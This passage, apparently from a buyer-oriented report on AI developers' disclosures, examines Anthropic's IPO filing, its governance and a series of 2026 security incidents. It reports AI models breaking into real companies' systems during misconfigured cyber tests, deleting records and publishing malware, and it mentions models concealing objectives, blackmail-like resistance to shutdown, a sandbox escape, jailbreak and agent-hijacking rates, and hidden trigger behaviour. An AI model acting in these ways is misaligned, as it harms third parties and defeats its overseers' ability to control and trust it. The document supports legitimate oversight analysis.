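Only investors have this right, so a hospital that relied on a false statement in the prospectus could not use it. The hospital still benefits from the care the company takes to avoid being sued. A sincere opinion that turns out to be wrong also generally doesn't count as a false statement, so "we believe our safeguards are adequate" would be hard to challenge.

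A listed company has to keep informing investors after it sells shares. Under rules the SEC adopted in 2023, it has four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once it decides the incident is material. A theft of Anthropic's model weights would very probably be material. California's law might not require Anthropic to report the theft even to the state unless someone was hurt.

### Long lists of risks, without probabilities

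The risk section of Anthropic's filing has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the same section of Meta's IPO filing, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Anthropic's risk section makes up about 30% of its filing.

SEC rules require a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares risky, but not to say how likely each one is. Lawyers tend to list risks freely because investors can't easily complain later about a risk the company disclosed. Companies also have good reason to leave out probabilities, since one that turned out to be wrong could give investors grounds to sue. Prospectuses therefore use "could" or "may" for remote dangers and near certainties alike, and the length of the list is poor evidence of how dangerous a company is.

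Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In the passage on this subject that ABC News quotes from the filing, Anthropic gives no number. It writes that "concerns have been raised", inside the company and elsewhere, that advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz objects that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and thinks it downplays the danger quite a lot. Amodei's figure is more informative than the filing's "could", though it covers AI in general and isn't an estimate of the risk from Anthropic's own models.

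Statements about the past are more useful. A company that describes a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened may be misleading its investors. In 2021 a federal appeals court let such a case proceed against Alphabet over a privacy bug in its Google+ social network. Lawyers therefore have a strong reason to describe past problems in the past tense, and a buyer short of time can look for those sentences.

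| Subject | What Anthropic says has happened | What it says could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse | People have got around them | They may do so again |
| Help with weapons | Its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone develop one | It expects future models to show them too |
| Hidden behaviour | Its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives | It may become less able to measure how well aligned its models are |
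| Resistance to shutdown | AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail | AI could try to manipulate people |
| Security tests | Four of its models got into outsiders' real systems | – |
| Computing power | It has underestimated how much it needs | If it overestimates, it may pay for equipment it doesn't use |

Most of this was already in Anthropic's system cards. But Anthropic has now repeated it in a document it can be sued over, which makes it harder to play down later.

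### Changes between versions

Anyone can download the different versions of an S-1 from the SEC's website and compare them. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) did this for a paragraph about the speed of Anthropic's research. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened.

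On 10 November Anthropic announced in the same paragraph that it had met its threshold for automated research. It also deleted a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so a bank that followed only those pages would have missed the news.

The deletion doesn't mean Anthropic had reclassified a model. Zinner points out that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, states that this model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The prospectus does not say which future models Anthropic had in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

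Questions from SEC staff may have prompted some of the edits. The SEC normally publishes its letters to a company, and the company's replies, no sooner than 20 business days after a registration statement takes effect. For Anthropic, that means mid-December at the earliest. Buyers can then read the letters to see how hard SEC staff pressed the company on safety.

### Disclosures that matter to customers

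Some of the risks Anthropic describes to investors are also risks to its customers. Anthropic's models write a large share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. Nolan quotes a warning that misaligned models used this way could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems or into the training of future models". A bank's own tests of Claude would probably not find a vulnerability introduced this way.

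Anthropic also admits to a conflict between competing and being careful. It writes that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that the models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Mills describes this as the tension critics have long warned about.

Anthropic warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. A customer that relies on a contractual promise of compensation should ask what funds or insurance would pay for it.

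The most immediate problem for some customers is Anthropic's dispute with the federal government. In February, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but in September a divided appeals panel let the designation stand. Anthropic now wants the full appeals court to consider the case. The company warns that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. A hospital with no defence work may not be affected, but a defence contractor should take legal advice before signing.

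Anthropic sells mostly to businesses and has built its reputation on safety, so it would probably lose more customers over a serious lapse than most of its rivals would. This gives it a commercial reason to be careful, at least about failures that customers would hear of.

### Who controls Anthropic

The filing shows who can overrule whom at Anthropic, which system cards and safety frameworks leave open. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains the company's five classes of shares.

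| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public; the co-founders also hold some | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
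| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders will keep their 50.1% of the vote even if they give away nearly all their other shares, and each has pledged to give away 80%. If a majority of them can't agree on how to cast those votes, the votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. The founders lose the 50.1% after 90 days with fewer than three of them remaining. Until then, the public generally "will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote, according to Anthropic.

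The Trust elects most of the directors, and its power has no end date. Anthropic says the trustees have no financial stake in the company and are experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Four of the five seats are filled, by Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None of them made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. He also concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule it if the employees agree.

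Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law lets shareholders of a listed company sue to enforce this duty if they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $83 a share, about 24,100 shares would be enough. They would struggle to win, because the law protects informed and disinterested directors unless no person of sound judgement would have approved their decision. Customers and the general public cannot sue over this duty.

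### Who could weaken the safety commitments

Anthropic's safety commitments are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a company policy that is not part of its certificate of incorporation, so shareholders have no vote on changes to it. Version 2 of the policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the Trust. If the directors weakened the policy against the Trust's wishes, the Trust could replace those it had elected. But if the managers, the board and the Trust all agreed on a change, nobody else could stop it.

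Anthropic says it created the Trust to help it balance its goals responsibly. The best argument for the structure is that outside shareholders can't remove managers who give up some profit for safety. When the shares began trading, Amodei said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

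Critics reply that nothing in the structure binds Anthropic to caution, and the documents support this. The directors must weigh safety against profit, but no rule sets how much weight safety gets, so the structure allows leaders to be cautious but would do little to restrain careless ones. In February 2026, when Anthropic already had both the Trust and its public benefit status, it withdrew its promise to pause development.

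Shareholders can also exert pressure without votes, because a falling share price makes it harder to raise money and to keep staff who are paid partly in shares. Mills puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion. Mowshowitz puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, and at that rate the commitments equal about 11 years of revenue. Anthropic is growing fast enough that the real burden should be lighter, but a long pause would still be very expensive.

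### What investors can see at other developers

Outsiders learn almost nothing from a confidential draft. When Anthropic (2026) announced its draft on 1 June, it did not disclose the price, the number of shares or any risks. A company must publish its S-1 and earlier drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted in June that OpenAI would probably have published its S-1 by the time Anthropic priced its shares. While a company's draft remains confidential, customers have to rely on its voluntary documents and whatever regulators and courts make public.

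OpenAI's structure is public in outline. Since its reorganisation in October 2025, a nonprofit foundation has appointed the board of the business, which is also a public benefit corporation. Delaware's attorney general agreed not to object on condition that directors consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. On paper this is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance, but outsiders would have trouble checking whether the directors comply.

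xAI belongs to SpaceX, which sold shares to the public in June 2026. Its investors therefore read about Grok as one part of a company that also makes rockets and satellites. A month before the sale, three public officials wrote to SpaceX about its reported governance plans. Levine, DiNapoli and Frost (2026), in *Letter to SpaceX re*, spoke for pension funds with more than $1 trillion. They objected to Elon Musk's voting control, his veto over his own removal as chief executive and mandatory arbitration of shareholders' claims, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald.

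Arbitration also matters to customers because it is usually private. A dispute over a misleading statement about Grok might never produce a public complaint or court record. The officials wrote before SpaceX published its filing, so a buyer should check whether the final terms include arbitration.

At Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, the AI laboratory is part of a much larger business, so a problem has to be larger to be material. A safety failure that cost $500 million would be about 3% of Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter. Alphabet's revenue had passed $100 billion a quarter by late 2025, so the same loss would be at most 0.5%. Alphabet might reasonably decide that investors did not need to know about it, even though a bank that uses Gemini might well want to know. Less disclosure in Alphabet's annual report is therefore weak evidence that Google has had fewer problems.

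| Developer | Where investors can read about it | Who has control |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own S-1 and, from now on, regular reports | Founders, with a Trust that elects most directors |
| OpenAI | Public S-1 expected in June 2026; not checked since | Nonprofit foundation |
| xAI | SpaceX's filings | Elon Musk |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's annual report | Alphabet's two founders, through special shares |
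| Meta | Meta's annual report | Mark Zuckerberg, through special shares |
| Microsoft | Microsoft's annual report | No single holder |

Before Anthropic's public filing, the investment research firm PitchBook (2026) wrote that the company's structure was simpler than OpenAI's because Anthropic was a single corporate entity. That advantage now looks smaller because Anthropic has five classes of shares.

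### Investors who asked for more

The most prominent request came from Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, who helps oversee pension funds for city workers. Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO* reports that in October he asked Anthropic to pause its share sale until it had answered concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development. Wallstreetcn's *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO* reports that he wanted full and transparent answers to concerns Anthropic itself had raised.

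Anthropic then opened talks with his office, according to La República's *Anthropic inicia conversaciones con el Contralor de Nueva York* (2026). But on 2 November he renewed the warning and also complained about weakened shareholder rights, as reported in Al Bayan's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* (2026). The same day, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) repeated the voting terms on its cover almost word for word.

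Levine had little leverage as an existing investor because the city's stake was worth less than $10 million, though the funds he oversees manage $330 billion, according to BFM Bourse's *Le superviseur des fonds de pension des employés municipaux new-yorkais*. He could have threatened not to buy shares in the offering, but it set a record anyway. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, also urged caution in a letter to prospective investors on 10 November. It had earlier asked Morgan Stanley, one of the banks selling the shares, to postpone the sale.

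Levine's two complaints may also conflict. Stronger shareholder rights would let investors demand more information about safety, but also punish a company that slowed down. Better disclosure does not have this drawback.

Partnership on AI's draft recommendations, published earlier in 2026, are meant to help companies decide which information about AI's impacts, risks and opportunities is material enough to include in financial, sustainability and other reports. Allison-Hope and Wallace argue that lists of programmes and practices are often less useful than answers to a few larger questions: where the real risks are concentrated, how the company's strategy differs from its competitors', and who in management and on the board is ultimately responsible. They also want companies to report on a regular schedule and in standard formats, so that readers can compare them.

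Anthropic's filing does well on responsibility because it describes the company's chain of control in detail. Few customers will read its 240,000 words, so it does badly on clarity. It cannot be comparable until rivals publish something similar. The recommendations are still a draft, and no company has to follow them.

Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the harm its products could do to other people. He compared the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with the charity Oxfam. He found that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. In the new document, Anthropic would have to explain who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. A hospital would need to answer the same questions about its own doctors,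 and no supplier's prospectus could contain the answers.

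## The 2026 security incidents set against earlier disclosures

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that four of its models had got into outsiders' real systems during security tests. It had told the public about three of these cases on 30 July 2026 and about the fourth, which happened in January, on 9 September. Before late July, Anthropic didn't know about any of these cases, so a bank couldn't have learned of them from the documents it published.

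### Anthropic's test incidents

All four cases happened during the kind of cybersecurity test that Anthropic regularly runs before releasing a model, in which the model has to break into a practice network and find hidden information. Anthropic told its models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the real internet. The tests came from the security company Irregular, so even specialists can make this mistake.

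| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database |
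| Unreleased research model | Broke into an unrelated company's systems, then stopped after recognising that they were real |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company found the first three incidents. OpenAI had disclosed a similar case on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 test runs, and it identified all three incidents the next day. It notified the victims on 27 July, and the two it could reach at first had not noticed the incidents.

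That search missed the January case. Anthropic found it only after gathering more records in August to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious, according to Infosecurity Magazine and Anthropic's September report.

### What the system cards had said

Anthropic's system cards had described milder forms of the same behaviour. In September, Anthropic gave two examples. Claude Fable 5 had reasoned its way to fixing prices in a business simulation, after earlier calling the practice unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' login details.

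The card for Mythos Preview also reported that the model had escaped from a restricted test environment and reached the internet, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026). But the testers had told it to try. A careful customer could have learned in April that a Claude model could break out, but not that one might attack a real company.

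Anthropic admitted that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real, so no system card could have reported the result. Still, Anthropic and Irregular had records of the incidents, and Anthropic conceded in July that both companies could have reviewed those records more thoroughly.

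The September report also describes a decision that customers would have wanted to know about. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra training, such as practice in accepting failure when a task is impossible, and one without. The version without it did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the normal variation, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now thinks dropping the training was a mistake. A buyer could ask any supplier whether it has made a similar trade-off.

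### The first explanation was too favourable

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that real systems were part of the exercise. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards this convenient conclusion. When researchers edited the record of the Mythos 5 run to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

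In July, Anthropic had also been somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself. When researchers later reran the model from that point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time. The September report also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records, which the July report hadn't mentioned.

A customer who read only the July report would have understood the main events roughly correctly but been too reassured about the models. Anthropic said it had been trying to disclose quickly, and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' stated beliefs. This is a drawback of disclosing quickly, but I would not want suppliers to wait until they have finished every analysis.

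Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where customers aren't asking Claude to attack anything and its safeguards are switched on. Its tests partly support this, because the filters on its public models would have blocked the three July incidents. But Anthropic also simulated programming and data work that a model could not finish without crossing a boundary. Claude Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, compared with 15% for Claude Opus 5 and none for Claude Mythos 5.1. The rates in normal work should be much lower, since most tasks can be finished without crossing a boundary. Even so, a bank that lets Claude change its software should check which of these models it is using.

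In a separate case, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing. This incident is harder to blame on a misconfiguration because the testers had given the model internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### OpenAI, Meta and Google

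The OpenAI case that prompted Anthropic's search was the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models got into the platform's production systems. OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21, so customers waited less than three weeks to learn of it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had named long-range autonomy, the relevant ability, but had set no threshold for it. A customer who had followed the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex would have known that OpenAI took the danger seriously in principle and interpreted its own rules narrowly.

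Meta and Google later confirmed cases of their own. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Meta had added loss of control over AI to its safety framework in April. Google's framework requires approval for internal uses that could be dangerous, but it is unclear whether that requirement covers routine security tests.

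### The Cathedral intrusion

On 26 October the Washington Post reported that Cathedral, a security start-up, had used AI agents to get into Anthropic's internal business systems in less than 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) notes that Cathedral was working under a programme that lets outside researchers test Anthropic's security. The agents got in through third-party software for tasks such as sales and administration.

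Cathedral reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged the systems also held some customers' and partners' contact details and basic account records. Anthropic said Cathedral did not reach customers' messages to Claude, Claude's answers, the company's AI code or its model weights.

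The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Cathedral wrote that its findings should be a wake-up call for every American company. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, had not fully followed the programme's rules and had not disclosed everything it did. Cathedral says it accessed as little data as possible.

Cathedral and Anthropic both had money at stake. Cathedral sells security tools, and investors already value it at $1.4 billion, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). Anthropic published its share prospectus on the day the story came out. The nearest thing to a neutral opinion comes from Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI programming company Cognition, who reviewed Cathedral's draft report at the newspaper's request. He thought the researchers had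 found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better. *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026) also reports his view that connecting outside applications to company systems is a huge problem for everyone.

Much of what the two sides say is compatible, because Anthropic could have had a weakness in its business systems while its customers' conversations stayed safe. But the public evidence on what Cathedral did not reach comes mainly from Anthropic. Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged "some of" the activity before Cathedral reported it, which suggests it missed the rest.

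Anthropic's published requirement that its hosting vendors undergo security audits is relevant to this risk, but customers can't check whether the vendors involved met it because nobody has named them. Even if the vendors did meet it, an audit would not normally show how much access Anthropic had given their software.

Earlier, in April, someone gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through a contractor. A security specialist quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) complained that "access controls are a policy, not an architecture".

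### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September, OpenAI staff found a hidden audio recorder in the company's executive conference room. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI concluded someone had installed it around 28 September. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by Ifeng.

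When the case became public on 13 October, Compton and Casiano (2026) reported in *Saudi national accused of planting recording device in OpenAI executive conference room* that OpenAI executives used the room for confidential discussions about research, product plans and business opportunities. The recorder's contents were encrypted, and Al-Monitor's *Saudi employee arrested for allegedly bugging OpenAI office* (2026) noted that it was unclear what, if anything, the device had captured. TechSpot reported that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights.

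Customers waited about 15 days for an announcement. Some of that delay was probably justified, because an announcement before the arrest could have warned whoever had planted the device. OpenAI says it reported the device to the FBI, according to Lacsina's *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room*.

### Which documents should have covered these risks

| Incident | Happened | Became public | Customers' wait | Document meant to address the risk |
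|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | 9 September | More than 7 months | System card |
| Three other Claude models | April at the earliest | 30 July | Up to 4 months | System card |
| OpenAI models and Hugging Face | July | 21 July | Less than 3 weeks | System card |
| Mythos 5 in UK government tests | Not checked | 4 August | Not known | System card |
| Meta and Google models | Not checked | August and September | Not known | System card |
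| Cathedral and Anthropic | Not clear | 26 October | Not known | Security audit |
| Recording device at OpenAI | About 28 September | 13 October | About 15 days | None |

The table simplifies a little. System cards are supposed to tell customers how a model behaves, so the models' conduct belongs there. But no published document clearly covered the risk from the faulty test environment that connected Claude to the internet. A system card reports test results and may say little about whether the test environment was secure. A SOC 2 audit of Anthropic's commercial products would probably leave out the infrastructure used for these tests, which had no access to customer data.

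Security audits are meant to prevent intrusions like the Cathedral one, but an audit may cover only the systems that run the product. A buyer should ask whether it also covers the sales and support systems that hold customers' contact details. As for the recording device, an auditor might check who can enter OpenAI's offices. But audit reports concern the services customers buy, and safety frameworks concern models and their weights, so neither would normally cover what executives say in a meeting.

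Anthropic published its July test incidents six days after finding them, but at least one had gone undetected for about three months. California's 15-day deadline would not have shortened that delay, because it starts only at discovery. How often a supplier reviews its test records may therefore matter more than how quickly it publishes what it finds.

### Credit for disclosure and the advantage of silence

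The companies argue that disclosing incidents promptly is itself good practice. Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing its report and encouraged other developers to search their own records. It also released the record of the Mythos 5 run for others to study. Irregular praised Anthropic's "collaboration and transparency", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), though Irregular had its own reasons to speak well of Anthropic. In its response to California's lawsuit, OpenAI pointed to the reports it had published since July.

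This defence is strongest when the company could have kept quiet. Anthropic might never have been caught, but it told its victims about attacks they had not noticed. It deserves a good deal of credit for that, though it declined to name the victims. The other disclosures are weaker evidence of candour because Hugging Face already knew about the attack on it, the Washington Post had Cathedral's draft report, and prosecutors made the recording-device case public.

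A developer may also disclose only some of its incidents. If California is right that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of more than 80, a customer who relied on the public reports would have known about roughly a third of them.

The bigger difficulty is that a company that reports nothing looks safer. In June 2026 Anthropic had disclosed none of the four test incidents, though at least two had already happened. By mid-September it had disclosed all four. A buyer who counted incidents would have rated Anthropic, which had searched its records, below a competitor that reported none because it never searched.

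When incidents are rare, checking a small sample of runs reveals little more than not checking at all. In its first search, Anthropic found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If a competitor had the same rate and checked 1,000 random runs, it would have about a 96% chance of finding none. It could then truthfully tell customers that its review had found no incidents.

Silence isn't evidence of guilt either, since a company that has never run this kind of test may have nothing to report. Buyers can learn more by asking each supplier how many test records it has searched, over what period, and what it would have counted as an incident. A supplier that had searched five million records and found nothing would have a much better answer than one that had never looked.

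## Chinese open-weight models with few company documents

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai publish much less about safety than OpenAI or Anthropic. But many of their best models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Buyers and governments can therefore test these models without asking the developer, and several governments have done so.

### What the three companies publish

DeepSeek mostly publishes technical reports on how it built its models and how well they score. Its paper on R1, published in Nature in September 2025, gave an unusually full account of safety. DeepSeek rated the model without added controls as moderately safe, about level with an older OpenAI model, and considerably safer with the risk controls on DeepSeek's own service. A company that downloads R1 doesn't get those controls.

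Alibaba's reports on its Qwen models also focus on performance. Alibaba offers a separate open-weight model, Qwen3Guard, that screens questions and answers for harmful content. Any security certificates its cloud business holds cover hosted services, not a copy of Qwen on a customer's machines. Alibaba is listed in New York and Hong Kong, but Qwen is a small part of the company, so investors learn little about it from the annual report.

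Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, is easier to study as a business. It became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public when it sold shares in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government body that tests AI models. Z.ai has to publish its prospectus and regular reports in English and Chinese, and its directors can be liable for untrue statements in the prospectus. A buyer can use these documents to judge whether Z.ai will stay in business long enough to maintain its models. Its 2025 revenue was $105 million, less than Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

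China also requires companies that offer generative AI to the public on the mainland to assess the service's security and register with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the answers must pass. The standard's first risk category is content that violates "core socialist values".

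The regulator publishes a list of registered services, but not their test results. The rules also don't apply to a US bank that runs a downloaded Qwen model for its own staff. A foreign buyer can therefore infer little from registration except that the developer went through a Chinese approval process.

### No full safety framework

Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba do not appear to have published full safety frameworks, with danger thresholds and the steps they would take if a model reached one. Z.ai promised a framework when it signed the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign them, so they had not promised one. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave none of the three a grade above D- for safety frameworks.

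Z.ai has recently become somewhat more open. CAISI noted that the company published no results on hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards when it released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in August, Z.ai published GLM-5.3's scores on two hacking benchmarks and let vetted security partners test the model for two weeks before it released the weights. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds (quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026).

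The delay would be more reassuring if Z.ai had said what test result would have led it to withhold the weights. A developer can withdraw a hosted model or add filters to it, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

### What a buyer can check with the weights

A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can test it for as long as it likes and hire specialists to attack it. It can freeze the version and confirm with a checksum that the file hasn't changed, so last month's test results still apply. Customer data never has to leave the bank. With OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, the bank would have to rely on the developer's statements for much of this.

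Most of these advantages disappear if the bank uses the developer's hosted service. DeepSeek, for example, says in its privacy policy that it stores personal data in China. As a compromise, many companies have a cloud provider in their own country run the model.

| | Developer's own service | Another company's cloud | Buyer's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the data | The developer | The cloud company | Nobody outside |
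| Who decides when the model changes | The developer | The cloud company, subject to the contract | The buyer |
| Who provides filters | The developer | The cloud company or the buyer | The buyer |
| Whose security needs auditing | The developer's | The cloud company's | The buyer's |

The last two rows show a drawback of independence. A hospital that runs Qwen itself takes on work that OpenAI would otherwise do, and a badly secured hospital server may be a bigger risk than a well-run foreign one.

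Even with the weights, a buyer can't see the training data, so they can't tell whether the developer used pirated books or medical records, or copied another company's model.

Testing also cannot rule out hidden behaviour. Suppose a model writes unsafe code only when a request contains a phrase that occurs in one request in a million. A bank that tested 10,000 typical requests would have about a 1% chance of seeing the unsafe code. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that researchers found some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned politically sensitive topics. This may be an accident of training, but a bank's ordinary tests would still have missed it.

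The buyer also can't count on the developer to fix faults. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which provides the software without any warranty. A company that stays on one version to keep the model's behaviour stable also keeps that version's faults.

### What the government tests found

CAISI's first large test of Chinese models, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran the weights locally instead of using the developers' services, so the results are most relevant to companies that host the models themselves.

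The DeepSeek models did badly on security. With a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to be hijacked, which means following an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. This is a serious risk for a bank whose agent reads customers' emails, because an attacker could put instructions in one.

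CAISI is not neutral. The Commerce Secretary announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates", and CAISI's instructions include assessing foreign AI for security flaws and malign influence. But anyone can download the same weights and, with enough computing power, repeat the public parts of the test. Outsiders can't do this with most of Anthropic's or OpenAI's results.

CAISI's later findings were also less one-sided. In July 2026, it tested GLM-5.2 with 31 publicly known hijacking attacks planted in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. An automated system that generated new attacks needed more attempts against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, though fewer than against the American closed models. So the poor results for DeepSeek in 2025 are weak evidence about Z.ai's models in 2026.

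GLM-5.2's refusals were less consistent. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks without a stated bad purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models.

These comparisons partly reflect how CAISI set up the models. It tested the American models with their developers' external filters on and GLM-5.2 without any, because a company that hosts GLM-5.2 itself gets none. The results are therefore a fair comparison for a buyer that hosts the model, but Z.ai's own service may do better. CAISI also ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai appears to use too, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that the model was running correctly. A buyer that compresses a model further should test it again.

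### Developers' scores and independent scores

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and compared its results with DeepSeek's. V4 looked about as good as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen, but it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old, on the benchmarks CAISI had fixed in advance.

In software work, the gap between V4 and GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, depended heavily on the test. On a public set of problems, V4 solved 74% and GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On an unpublished test, which DeepSeek couldn't have prepared for, models had to rewrite programs in another language. V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On CAISI's overall scale, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 solves half the time.

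However, V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the most similar American model in price and ability, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. These figures use the developers' own prices, so a buyer that hosts V4 itself would have to work out its own costs.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones vary by task and model. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for GLM-5.3. A company that wants to summarise support calls can probably accept a lag of that size.

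### Safeguards that users can remove

Tests of GLM-5.3 mostly concern how criminals could use it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer Z.ai, got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques (*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

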